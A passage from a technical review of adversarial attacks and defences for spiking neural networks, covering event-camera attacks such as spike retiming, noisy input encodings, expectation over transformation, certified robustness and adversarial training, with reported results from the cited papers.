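5. Sort the flips by their measured effect and remove the weakest ones for as long as the input stays misclassified. A binary search finds the cut-off without testing every flip.

The pruning in step 5 does not guarantee the smallest possible perturbation, because step 3 measures the effect of each flip before later flips are made, and flips can have a different effect in combination.

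Lun and colleagues attacked 100 correctly classified inputs from each of three datasets, with ten binary frames per input. The datasets included DVS-Gesture, which contains recordings of 11 gestures, and CIFAR10-DVS, which contains CIFAR-10 images converted to event recordings.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Success with fewer than 200 changes | Success with fewer than 800 changes | Median changes with no limit |
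|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST, PLIFNet | 99.57% | 63% | 99% | 171 |
| DVS-Gesture, VGGSNN | 95.14% | 21% | 52% | 769.5 |
| CIFAR10-DVS, ResNet-18 | 78.20% | 38% | 82% | 303 |

With no limit on the number of changes, the attack succeeded on every input. An earlier attack, SpikeFool, also succeeded on every CIFAR10-DVS input but needed a median of 491 changes. The number of changes needed varied widely across DVS-Gesture recordings, with a mean of 1,732, more than twice the median.

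A CIFAR10-DVS input has 128 × 128 pixels, two polarities and ten frames, or 327,680 elements, so the limit of 800 changes is 0.24% of the input. But most of those elements are empty, and figures from Yu and colleagues imply roughly 100,000 spikes per recording, so 800 changes is equivalent to nearly 1% of the spikes.

The basic attack, which only flips the elements with the largest gradients, succeeded on 69% of the CIFAR10-DVS inputs within the 800-change limit. The margin loss raised this to 72%, the measured flips to 75%, pruning to 78% and PDSG to 82%. With only 100 inputs, each gain of three or four points could be due to chance. The drop in the median number of changes, from 450 to 303, is better evidence that the additions help.

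### Moving spikes in time

SNNs can learn from the timing of spikes as well as their number. *Beyond Rate Coding* (2025) demonstrates this by reversing the spike trains in a dataset of spoken digits. Each input neuron still fires the same number of spikes, but trained networks make more mistakes.

The spike-retiming attack of Yu and colleagues exploits this sensitivity. It can only move spikes to other time bins at the same pixel and polarity, without creating, deleting or resizing any. Each spike must stay within the recording, and no two spikes may share a bin. Each pixel's total spike count therefore stays the same, so a defence that checks these totals cannot detect the attack. The number of spikes in each frame can change.

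The attacker has to choose among whole-number shifts, which have no gradient. Yu and colleagues solve this with a method similar to a surrogate gradient. For each spike, the attack keeps a score for every possible destination and converts the scores to probabilities. It then builds two versions of the input, a discrete one for the forward pass and a smooth one for the backward pass.

The soft version divides each spike among its possible destination bins according to their probabilities. For example, if a spike in bin 3 has probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for bins 2, 3 and 4, those bins receive those fractions of the spike. The result is differentiable but violates the attack's constraints.

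To obey them, the strict version of the attack sorts all candidate moves by probability and goes through the list once, accepting a move only if its destination is free and the budget allows it. The spike in the example moves to bin 4 if no other spike is already there.

The network always processes the strict version, but the gradient flows through the soft one:

x_PIL = x_strict + ( x_soft − stopgrad(x_soft) )

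The bracket equals zero in the forward pass. In the backward pass, "stopgrad" blocks the gradient of the second term, so only the gradient of the soft version remains. The attack updates the scores with signed gradient steps, as in PGD, for 20 or 40 iterations. Its objective is the classification loss minus two penalties, one for crowding several spikes into a bin and one for exceeding the budget. Using the soft version in both passes lowered attack success on binary DVS-Gesture frames from 98.5% to 84.3% (VGGSNN, B1 = 8,000).

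Yu and colleagues tested the attack on N-MNIST, DVS-Gesture and CIFAR10-DVS with ten time bins. The table gives success rates on the DVS-Gesture test recordings that the VGGSNN networks classified correctly before the attack. The networks' clean accuracy was 95.14% on binary frames and 94.79% on integer frames.

| Budget | Binary frames | Integer frames |
|---|---|---|
| Every spike may move by 1 bin | 96.4% | 65.9% |
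| Every spike may move by up to 3 bins | 100% | 85.0% |
| Total shift of 2,000 bins | 53.3% | 14.7% |
| Total shift of 8,000 bins | 98.5% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 spikes moved | 55.8% | 21.6% |
| 4,000 spikes moved | 98.9% | 67.4% |

Moving 4,000 spikes affects 2.45% of the spikes in a DVS-Gesture recording. The one-bin budget lets the attacker move every spike, which helps explain its high success rate even though it sounds stricter. Integer frames are harder to attack than binary frames, probably because later layers combine counts smoothly, whereas moving a spike between binary frames switches one element fully off and another fully on.

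The rule against adding or deleting spikes can force an attacker to change many more elements. On binary CIFAR10-DVS frames, moving 4,000 spikes, which can change up to 8,000 elements, fooled a ResNet-18 on 80% of inputs. SDA, which is not bound by this rule, reached 82% on a similar ResNet-18 by changing fewer than 800 elements.

Yu and colleagues argue that the attack is realistic because event cameras have timestamp noise and readout delays. With ten bins, though, moving a spike into the next bin means shifting it by about a twentieth of the recording on average, which is large for sensor noise. The attack also weakens when the bins are narrower. On binary DVS-Gesture frames, the success rate with 4,000 moved spikes fell from 98.9% with ten bins to 48.0% with 20 and 13.3% with 40.

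Training on retimed inputs improved robustness but greatly reduced clean accuracy. For VGGSNN on integer DVS-Gesture frames, training against attacks that moved 4,000 spikes gave 51.38% robust accuracy under the same budget, compared with about 31% for the undefended network, as estimated from the attack's success rate. Clean accuracy fell from 94.79% to 72.22%. On binary frames, clean accuracy fell to 22.57% and robust accuracy was only 5.56%. Moderate filtering with simple noise filters lowered clean accuracy by tens of percentage points and barely hindered the attack.

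### A separate gradient for each time step

Under direct encoding, an attacker who alters a photograph needs one perturbation for all time steps, so it makes sense to average the gradients over time. An event recording has a different frame at each step, and the attacker can change each frame in its own way. The Temporal Granularity Attack (TG-Attack) of Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Temporal Granularity*, uses this freedom. With g(t) as the gradient at step t, a one-step attack changes from

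x′(t) = x(t) + ε · sign( [g(1) + … + g(T)] / T )

to

x′(t) = x(t) + ε · sign( g(t) ).

Suppose the gradients for one pixel are +3 at the first step and −1 at the second. Their average is positive, so the usual attack raises the pixel by ε at both steps. To a first approximation, the loss grows by 3ε − ε = 2ε. TG-Attack raises the pixel by ε at the first step and lowers it by ε at the second, so the loss grows by 3ε + ε = 4ε. The two attacks are equally strong only when a pixel's gradients never have opposite signs.

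The supplement to *On the Role of Temporal Granularity* reports that TG-Attack gains up to 5% on CIFAR10-DVS over standard PGD with averaged gradients. TG-Attack uses separate gradients for each time step, which Liang and colleagues had already computed in 2020. On still images, it requires access to the encoded sequence inside the system, because a single altered photograph cannot vary between steps. Xu, Gu and colleagues also use the gradients at each step to estimate that step's sensitivity, and they base their defence, TG-Reg, on these estimates.

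The timestep-compressed attack also works through the time steps separately, but it is designed to be fast. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Timestep-Compressed Attack on Spiking Neural Networks through Timestep-Level Backpropagation*, consider an attacker who intercepts a camera's images and must alter each within 33 milliseconds, the time between frames at 30 frames per second. An ordinary attack on an eight-step SNN must run all eight steps forwards and backwards before changing the image.

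Kang and colleagues found that FGSM succeeded about as often when they blocked gradients from flowing between time steps. Their attack therefore updates the perturbation after each window of one or more steps. It stops once the accumulated cross-entropy loss passes a threshold, so it takes less time on images that are easier to attack.

The first time steps are normally wasted because the neurons have not yet charged up, and a network that hardly fires gives poor gradients. The attacker avoids this by preparing membrane potentials for each class in advance and starting from those. The potentials need limits to be useful. On VGG-11 with CIFAR-10, keeping them between 0.2 and 0.5 raised the success rate of an attack with a single one-step window from 14.8% to 87.8%.

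On the same network and dataset (ε = 8/255), the method cut attack time by up to 56.6% in the white-box setting and 57.1% in the black-box setting, at a comparable success rate. On VGG-11 with CIFAR-100, it was no better than existing attacks. Kang and colleagues limited PGD to two iterations for the comparison, so their results apply to fast attacks and are weak evidence of how robust a network is against an attacker with more time.

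### Raw event streams and energy use

An attacker may not have access to the frames a system builds from events. In *Raw Event-Based Adversarial Attacks for Spiking Neural Networks with Configurable Latencies*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead attack the raw event stream of systems with adjustable input latency. They relax binary spikes into continuous values so they can use gradients, sample different latencies during the attack, and penalise changes that make the stream less sparse. They report higher success rates than earlier methods on four event datasets, including N-MNIST and CIFAR10-DVS.

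Other attacks increase energy use rather than change the prediction. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) raised the number of synaptic operations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 while preserving the predicted class on at least 98% of inputs.

### Testing every one-step change to speech

Gradient attacks on event data can miss harmful changes, and usually nobody knows how many. Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, avoided this problem by testing every possible shift of a single spike by one time bin. The classifier recognises 35 spoken commands, which a model of the inner ear has converted to spikes, and its input counts those spikes in 5-millisecond bins. Testing every shift in 100 recordings produced 725,070 predictions.

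Moving a single spike could make the network misclassify 13 of the 84 recordings it had classified correctly. There were 5,157 such moves, but 9,031 others corrected a mistake, so average accuracy still rose slightly, from 84.00% to 84.54%.

The vulnerability was concentrated in a few recordings, with five accounting for 93.21% of the harmful moves and two for 68.47%. Dikmen found no significant difference in vulnerability between early and late spikes.

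Validation accuracy did not predict the number of harmful moves for two smaller SNNs trained from different random seeds. Their accuracies were 72.3% and 72.5%, but on the same 100 recordings one had 790 harmful moves and the other had 15,773. Four recordings accounted for nearly all of the 15,773.

The complete results also show that 100 random moves per correctly classified recording would find 7.6 of the 13 vulnerable recordings on average. The 100 moves that surrogate gradients ranked highest found seven or eight. One recording had a single harmful move among 6,941. Dikmen ranked the moves only once, from the gradient at the original input, so an attack that recomputes its gradients might do better.

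### Correcting for lost and shifted events

Event data can also change without an attacker, when a sensor drops events or records their times inaccurately. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PAFS*, propose a defence against such faults that leaves the trained network unchanged. PAFS stands for perturbation-aware firing scaffolds, and training it takes three stages:

1. Add a small trainable module, called an adapter, after the network's last encoder block and train it on clean and corrupted recordings.
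2. Look for firing patterns that accompany the adapter's remaining errors. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.4, the error for that class is +0.6. PAFS multiplies each late-layer neuron channel's firing at each time step by these errors, averages the products over training examples, and uses singular value decomposition to extract the four strongest patterns per layer.
3. Train a linear layer that measures how strongly these patterns occur in a new input and adds a correction to the class outputs.

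All of this adds only 0.34% to one network's parameter count. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested three corruptions: deleting all events in 30% of the recording, shifting event times by up to two units, and changing the speed by a factor of two. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three corruptions and three runs.

| Dataset and network | Adapter alone | PAFS |
|---|---|---|
| DailyAction-DVS, Spikformer | 87.97% | 88.97% |
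| DailyAction-DVS, Spikingformer | 93.39% | 95.23% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, Spikingformer | 46.61% | 46.78% |
| DVS-Gesture-Chain, Spikformer | 58.65% | 61.71% |

Clean accuracy barely changed on the first three and rose by one point on the last. The largest gain, 3.06 points, came on DVS-Gesture-Chain, where the order of gestures matters, but the standard deviation between runs there was more than four points. On the hardest corruption in that dataset, the deleted interval, PAFS raised accuracy from 34.23% to 37.88%, while a small network that only adjusted the original class outputs, without using firing patterns, reached 37.86%.

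These corruptions are random, whereas an attacker would choose which events to remove or shift. Liu, Sun and colleagues did not test PAFS against adversarial attacks, so its gains are not yet evidence of robustness to SDA or spike retiming.

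## Input encoding and deliberate randomness

Designers of SNNs can deliberately add randomness to the input, hoping to mask an attacker's small changes. Poisson encoding adds randomness as a side effect, and newer encodings let the designer choose the amount of noise. These encodings raise measured robust accuracy but usually lower clean accuracy, by about 1 point in some tests and about 20 in others. Part of the measured gain disappears when the attacker averages gradients over the randomness, and some published tests did not include this averaging.

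### The claim of inherent robustness

Two early comparisons from Purdue University supported the idea that SNNs naturally resist attacks. The first, *A Comprehensive Analysis on Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks* (Sharmin, Panda and colleagues, 2019), tested three versions of a VGG-9 network on CIFAR-10: an ANN, an SNN converted from an ANN, and an SNN trained directly with spikes. Both SNNs received Poisson-encoded images. Under untargeted white-box FGSM at ε = 8/255, the ANN lost 27.8 points of accuracy, the directly trained SNN 35.5 and the converted SNN 43.5. Both SNNs lost less accuracy than the ANN under a targeted white-box attack. Under untargeted attacks, they lost less only when all three networks received the same adversarial examples, computed on a separately trained network. Sharmin and colleagues guessed that the randomness of spiking explained the SNNs' advantage.

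In the second comparison, *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020) tested more networks and used a stronger attack than in the first. The table gives robust accuracy under 7 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. The adversarial examples for the transfer attacks came from a separately trained ANN.

| Network and attack | ANN | Converted SNN | SNN trained further with surrogate gradients |
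|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-5, CIFAR-10, white-box | 1.8% | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| VGG-5, CIFAR-10, transfer | 9.3% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, white-box | 1.9% | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, transfer | 41.5% | 41.6% | 46.5% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100, white-box | 8.5% | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100, transfer | 15.6% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

The SNN trained with surrogate gradients has a small advantage in most rows, but no network is usable under white-box attack. An ANN substitute resembles the ANN target more closely than it does the SNNs, but this doesn't fully explain the advantage. The VGG-5 SNN still led the ANN by 17.0% to 13.8% when the adversarial examples came from a spiking substitute.

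The 2019 paper reported stronger adversarial examples from SNNs, while the 2020 paper reported stronger ones from ANNs. The papers used different networks and also different methods of attacking SNNs. The 2019 attack copied the SNN's weights into an ANN and differentiated the ANN, whereas the 2020 attack used surrogate gradients. Some of what looked like a property of SNNs was probably due to the attack method.

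Sharmin and colleagues attributed the robustness they saw partly to the discrete input. When they cut the number of time steps of a VGG-5 from 150 to 50, which makes Poisson encoding coarser, accuracy under transferred FGSM attacks rose by about 5 points and clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 87.5%. Converted SNNs did not show this effect. They ran for 300 to 2,000 steps, long enough for the random spikes to average out to each pixel's brightness.

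The other reason was the leak. In their version of the neuron, the potential keeps a share λ at each step and adds the full input v. With a constant input, it reaches the threshold θ after

n = log(1 − (1 − λ)θ/v) / log λ

steps, rounded up. A neuron whose input is a tenth of the threshold fires after 11 steps if λ = 0.99, after 14 steps if λ = 0.95, and never if λ = 0.9. More leak therefore silences weakly driven neurons, which can then no longer pass on a perturbation. Lowering λ to 0.95 raised accuracy under transferred FGSM and PGD by 3 to 6 points.

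However, sparse firing cannot be the main cause. Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks*, point out that SNNs with direct encoding also fire sparsely but can be less robust than ANNs. Kundu, Pedram and Beerel (2021), in *HIRE-SNN*, found that using fewer time steps does not make directly encoded SNNs significantly more robust.

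In *RSC-SNN*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) attacked VGG-5 networks on CIFAR-10 with 7 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. Accuracy under attack was 0.12% for the ANN, 0.03% for the SNN with direct encoding, and 22.16% for the SNN with Poisson encoding. The SNN with direct encoding was no more robust than the ANN, so the difference must come from the encoding rather than the spiking neurons.

### How Poisson encoding affects a perturbation

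If an attacker raises a pixel's brightness by 8/255, the pixel's chance of spiking at each step rises by about 3 percentage points. With the same random numbers before and after the attack, its spike train over eight steps would have a 77% chance of staying exactly the same, so most of the attacker's changes would never reach the network.

The changes that do reach the network are whole spikes, and their average effect is exactly what the attacker intended. Wu and colleagues show that, for a linear layer with weights W, an attack that changes the image from x to x + δ moves the layer's expected output from Wx to W(x + δ), as it would with direct encoding.

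The effect of this shift depends on its size relative to the noise. Suppose all weights have the same size w and each input has a variance of 0.19 per step, roughly the average that Liu and colleagues measured for one Poisson-encoded photograph. A 3 × 3 filter in the first layer has 27 inputs. A perturbation of 8/255 aligned with its weights shifts its average output over eight steps by 0.85w, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.80w, so the attack is barely distinguishable from chance variation. For a unit that sees all 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the shift is 96w and the noise only 8.5w. Later layers combine information from large parts of the image, so an attacker who finds the right direction for the perturbation can still succeed.

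The noise can help in two other ways. A network that trains on noisy images learns to ignore small changes, which is real robustness. The noise also disturbs the gradient the attacker computes, but a more careful attacker can undo that effect.

### The price in clean accuracy

Poisson encoding lowers accuracy on unaltered images partly because it adds noise to them too. Over eight steps, the noise in a mid-grey pixel is typically more than five times the largest change in an attack at 8/255. Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and Gu (2025), in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in SNNs Through Signed Rate Encoding*, give a second reason. With direct encoding, designers usually centre pixel values around zero because it helps training. They cannot do this with Poisson encoding, which uses the values as spike probabilities that must lie between 0 and 1.

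Their remedy, signed rate encoding, subtracts the average image of the dataset and lets the input spikes be +1 or −1. A pixel with a centred value of −0.3 produces a −1 at 30% of time steps and nothing at the others. For a centred value x, the spike variance is |x|(1 − |x|), which is small near zero. If a pixel has brightness 0.5 and the average at that position is 0.4, its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

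But some pixels become noisier. A black pixel in the same place had no noise before and now has a variance of 0.24. To measure randomness, Mukhoty and colleagues calculated the number of positions at which two independent encodings of an image differ at a given time step. For CIFAR-10, the average fell from 994 of 3,072 positions to 942. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it fell from 1,107 to 830. For CIFAR-100, it rose slightly, from 953 to 964.

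They report higher clean accuracy with signed encoding, but expected that less noise might reduce robustness somewhat. To compensate, they trained the networks on a new attack, the sparse encoding attack, which alters the encoded spikes directly. At each time step, it finds the permitted change to each element that should raise the loss most, then keeps the k changes that should raise it most overall. The attack acts after the random draw, so the noise does not protect against it. Networks with signed encoding and this training had higher robust accuracy than those trained on FGSM or PGD images.

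*Revisiting Direct Encoding* (He, 2025) instead traces most of the gap in clean accuracy to the learned convolution that direct encoding applies to the image before the first spikes. Rate encoding usually turns raw pixels into spikes. On CIFAR-10 with four time steps, direct encoding reached 95.60%, while rate encoding reached 86.67% on raw pixels and 95.62% with a learned convolution in front of the encoder. But this last encoder compares the same features with a threshold at every step, without any random draw. The experiment measured only clean accuracy, so it doesn't show that a random encoding could be as accurate and still resist attacks.

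### Stochastic quantization encoding

Between the heavy noise of Poisson encoding and the complete absence of noise in direct encoding, Liu and colleagues introduce an adjustable encoding. Stochastic quantization encoding (SQE) divides the brightness range into N equal intervals and, at each time step, rounds a pixel x at random to one of the two nearest levels:

s(t) = ⌈xN⌉/N with probability p, and ⌊xN⌋/N with probability 1 − p, where p = xN − ⌊xN⌋

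The brackets ⌈ ⌉ and ⌊ ⌋ round up and down to a whole number. The closer the pixel is to the upper level, the more often it takes that level, so the average is always x. The variance at each step is

p(1 − p)/N², which is at most 1/(4N²).

With N = 1, the only levels are 0 and 1, and the method is Poisson encoding. As N grows, the levels move closer together and the method approaches direct encoding. At N = 255, it is identical to direct encoding for 8-bit images, because every pixel value is exactly one of the levels.

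A pixel of brightness x = 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise when N = 1, with a variance of 0.21. When N = 4, xN is 1.2, so the pixel becomes 0.25 with probability 0.8 and 0.5 with probability 0.2, and the variance falls to 0.01. But N sets only the maximum noise, so a larger N can make a particular pixel noisier. For example, a pixel of brightness 0.5 has no noise when N = 2 but some when N = 3.

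The table compares the three encodings on networks without any other defence (T = 8, ε = 8/255). SQE uses N = 2 on CIFAR-10 and N = 3 on CIFAR-100.

| Dataset and network | Encoding | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD, 50 steps | Transferred PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | Direct | 90.85% | 0.00% | 7.38% |
| | SQE | 87.36% | 6.36% | 62.65% |
| | Poisson | 81.67% | 14.66% | 62.89% |
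| CIFAR-10, WRN-16 | Direct | 94.05% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| | SQE | 88.95% | 6.06% | 72.98% |
| | Poisson | 83.20% | 14.29% | 71.53% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-16 | Direct | 73.44% | 0.00% | 0.42% |
| | SQE | 67.82% | 1.61% | 43.83% |
| | Poisson | 54.07% | 7.93% | 39.53% |

In the white-box column, SQE falls between the other two encodings, as expected from its design. On CIFAR-100, it loses 5.6 points of clean accuracy and gains only 1.6 points of robust accuracy, which is a poor trade-off. With N = 8 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under every attack was already close to zero.

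The differences in the transfer column are probably much smaller than they look. All the substitute networks used direct encoding, so they matched the directly encoded targets closely and the others poorly. An attacker who knew about the random encoding would train a substitute that also used it.

SQE works better with adversarial training. Liu and colleagues added it to a WRN-16 trained with RAT, the regularised adversarial training used in SNN-RAT (CIFAR-10, T = 8, ε = 8/255). Clean accuracy fell from 92.14% to 88.91%, and robust accuracy under 50-step PGD rose from 13.12% to 26.63%.

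### Averaging over the randomness

The other attacks on the same WRN-16 give reason to doubt the 26.63%. APGD is normally at least as strong as PGD, and with direct encoding and ten iterations each, it reduced accuracy to 19.26%, compared with 20.45% for PGD. With SQE, APGD was much weaker, reducing accuracy only to 48.43%, compared with 33.71% for PGD.

This is probably due to APGD's adaptive step size, which depends on comparing losses across iterations. Under a random encoding, the loss varies from run to run even for the same image. A loss that is high by chance can make a mediocre image look like the best so far, and a few that are low by chance can shrink the step too early. PGD with a fixed step never compares losses, so the noise harms it less.

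The APGD figure is therefore weak evidence of the defence's strength, and it also inflates the average accuracy of 34.07% that Liu and colleagues report across five attacks. An attacker would use the strongest of the five, which leaves 26.63%.

PGD suffers from the noise as well, because each gradient reflects a single random encoding. An attacker can correct for this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which aims to raise the average loss over all random draws r. At each iteration, the attacker encodes the current image K times and averages the gradients:

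G = (1/K) · [∇L(x′, r₁) + ∇L(x′, r₂) + … + ∇L(x′, r_K)]

Suppose the gradient for one pixel is +1 on average, with a standard deviation of 3 between draws. PGD uses only the sign. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a single draw gives the correct sign 63% of the time. Averaging 16 draws raises this to 91%, and averaging 64 raises it to 99.6%.

Liu and colleagues tried several surrogate functions and RGA, and reported the strongest combination for each attack, but they do not describe averaging over the encoding's randomness. Their 26.63% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a standard attack might lower it considerably. A convincing test would increase K until robust accuracy stopped falling, then classify the finished images with fresh random numbers.

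### Gaussian noise and randomised smoothing

Wu and colleagues ran an attack with averaging against a defence that uses Gaussian noise in place of random spikes. The defence, randomised smoothing coding (RSC), adds noise to the image once, clips the result to the valid brightness range, and feeds the same noisy image to the network at every step. They also tried fresh noise at each step, which gave better clean accuracy but much less robustness. That makes sense, because fresh noise partly averages out over time.

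The table gives their results for VGG-5 on CIFAR-10 with 7 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. The number after RSC is the noise level.

| Encoding | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 90.69% | 0.03% | not reported |
| Poisson | 83.18% | 22.16% | not reported |
| RSC, 0.1 | 80.29% | 37.28% | 28.72% |
| RSC, 0.5 | 78.67% | 58.94% | 48.93% |

Averaging lowered robust accuracy by about 9 points at the lower noise level and 10 at the higher. Most of the gain remained, so the noise does more than confuse the attacker. But the remaining robustness is uncertain, because the attacks used only seven steps and the same triangular surrogate as the training. On ImageNet with a SEW ResNet-18, RSC lowered clean accuracy from 64.40% to 53.79% and raised accuracy under PGD without averaging from 0.00% to just 7.38%.

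Wu and colleagues also trained the SNN to imitate the outputs of an accurate ANN to recover some clean accuracy. This raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 1.74 points on clean images and 2.70 points under PGD.

They argue that RSC and Poisson encoding are equivalent in concept, since both add zero-mean noise and produce similar images. The similarity is weak evidence because they compared encodings averaged over the time steps, and any encoding that preserves average brightness would look similar. They also stress a difference between the two, which is that the variance of Poisson noise, x(1 − x), depends on the pixel, so an attacker changes the noise along with the image. The variance of RSC's Gaussian noise stays the same before clipping.

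The name RSC comes from randomised smoothing, a method that can prove that no attack of a certain size will succeed. Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a smoothed one, which returns the class that the original predicts most often when the input is noisy. A network that classifies a single noisy copy of the input, as in RSC, benefits from the noise but has no such proof.

### What a certificate guarantees

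Mukhoty and colleagues derived the first such proof for SNNs with Poisson encoding, which they call rate encoding. Because each encoding is random, they can treat the network as f and a vote over many encodings as g. Suppose the winning class has a probability of at least p, with p above one half. The vote then cannot change under any perturbation δ for which

|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_d| < (p − 0.5) / (T · 3^(T−1)),

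where d is the number of pixel values. The limit applies to the sum of all changes, known as the L1 norm, and not to each pixel separately.

The proof bounds how much a class probability can change for a given change in the input. With one time step, changing a pixel by some amount changes the distribution of its spike by the same amount, so no class probability can change by more than the sum of the pixel changes. The prediction stays the same as long as the predicted class's probability remains above one half. With more time steps, the same perturbation can affect more spikes, so the certified radius shrinks.

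Nobody can calculate p exactly, so it has to come from sampling:

1. Encode the image several times and note the most frequent class.
2. Encode it m more times and count how often that class wins.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound for p. If it is below 0.5, return no answer. Otherwise, return the class and its radius.

If 100 encodings all agree, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.933. For T = 1, this gives a radius of 0.433, or 110 brightness levels in total.

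Such a guarantee fails only with the small probability chosen in advance, and unlike robust accuracy measured with PGD, it cannot fall when someone invents a better attack. But it covers only very small perturbations. At T = 1, the radius is at most 0.5, which allows a change of 127 brightness levels in one pixel or of one level in 127 pixels. An attack at 8/255 can change a CIFAR-10 image by 24,576 levels in total, almost 200 times as much. At T = 4 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.0037, less than one brightness level. From T = 5 on, even perfect agreement is not enough to certify any change to an 8-bit image.

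Mukhoty and colleagues suggest that a tighter bound might exist, and a short argument gives one. If the original and altered images are encoded with the same random numbers, changing a pixel by an amount d changes its spike at any given step with probability d. The chance that any spike changes across all pixels and T steps is therefore at most T times the sum of the pixel changes. No class probability can change by more than this, so the radius is at least (p − 0.5)/T. At T = 4 and p = 0.9, the radius is at least 0.1, or about 25 levels. This is far better, but still about a thousandth of the total change the usual attack is allowed.

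Gaussian noise gives more useful certificates. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p_a and p_b are the probabilities of the two most likely classes, the vote is safe against any perturbation whose Euclidean length is below

(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_a = 0.9 and p_b = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. An attack that changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a length of 1.74, so the certificate falls short by a factor of less than three. The result holds for any classifier, including an SNN, but Wu and colleagues did not calculate certificates for their networks.

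Every certificate based on smoothing applies to the vote over repeated runs of the network, not to a single run. Mukhoty and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving before 20 encodings per image, but 20 runs still use about 20 times the energy of one, which matters for networks whose main attraction is low power. Calculating a certificate takes even more runs.

Another way to obtain guarantees is to calculate, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron could take under any permitted perturbation. Methods that do this for ANNs do not transfer directly to SNNs, because spiking neurons behave differently and have different input formats. In *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022) adapted these methods to SNNs and trained networks to tighten the resulting bounds.

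### Noise and leak inside the network

A designer can also put the randomness in the neurons. *Enhancing the Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks with Stochastic Gating Mechanisms* (2024) introduces StoG, in which random gates decide whether spikes pass from one layer to the next. The paper's theoretical analysis treats the gates as a regulariser that keeps errors from growing as they pass through the network. *Random heterogeneous spiking neural network for adversarial defense* (2025) gives the neurons random time constants, so they leak at different, unpredictable rates. Both methods make the attacker's gradient noisy, so a fair test of either needs the same averaging as a test of SQE.

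*FEEL-SNN* (2024) uses a related idea, mainly through filtering. Its frequency encoding removes different frequencies from the image at different time steps, so a perturbation concentrated in a few frequencies reaches the network only at some of those steps. *FEEL-SNN* also lets neurons learn their own leak factors for each time step, whereas Sharmin and colleagues used one fixed value for the whole network. A fixed filter is easy to differentiate, so a white-box attacker can include it in the backward pass.

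### Codes based on spike timing

Some encodings represent brightness by the time of a spike instead of the number of spikes. In first-spike or latency coding, each input value x between 0 and 1 produces one spike, and larger values spike earlier. Lu, Ding and Yu (2026), in *Latency Coding for Efficient and Low-Latency Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, place the spike at step

t = ⌈(1 − x)T⌉.

With T = 4, a value of 0.69 spikes at step 2, and lowering it by 8/255 does not change the step. A value of 0.76 spikes at step 1, but the same reduction delays it to step 2. If values are evenly distributed, a reduction of this size moves about one spike in eight. The rounding removes most of a perturbation, but it is deterministic, so a white-box attacker can work out which values are close to a boundary.

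Experimental results are mixed on whether spike timing improves robustness. Bagheri, Simeone and Rajendran (2018), in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, found that encoding the input by spike time was significantly less robust than encoding it by spike rate. But at the output, choosing the class whose neuron fires first was more robust than counting spikes. They attribute this to the number of acceptable output patterns, since any pattern in which the correct neuron fires first counts as correct.

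Ding, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Spike timing reshapes robustness against attacks in spiking neural networks*, found the opposite for the input. On MNIST, networks with first-spike input were more robust than an ANN under black-box FGSM, however the output was read. They also tested a code in which each pixel's spikes form an unbroken block and all blocks end together. A small converted SNN with this code kept 96.41% accuracy under PGD with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, while Poisson encoding added almost no robustness to converted networks.

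These results are weak evidence of how the networks would perform against a determined attacker. Ding and colleagues computed the attacks on their converted networks from the original ANN, whose gradients contain no information about spike times. The networks had just 100 hidden neurons, and MNIST is far easier than CIFAR-10.

The evidence on larger networks concerns accidental damage to images. Lu and colleagues compared latency coding with rate coding on a SEW ResNet-18 with four time steps, using images corrupted by noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts. Latency coding lowered the mean corruption error from 56.9% to 50.8% on CIFAR-100 and by 0.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

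## Adversarial training and other robust training objectives

In adversarial training, the network learns from attacked images, and the input encoding stays the same. This is slow for SNNs because each attack must run through every time step, and its effectiveness is limited by the quality of the surrogate gradients used to compute those attacks. Among the methods tested with several surrogates, training an ANN adversarially and then converting it into an SNN gives the best results.

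### The min-max objective

Adversarial training looks for the network weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ of L(f(x′), y) ], with x′ within the perturbation budget ε.

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the resulting images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the training program approximates it with one or more gradient steps on each batch of images, then updates the weights and attacks the next batch from scratch.

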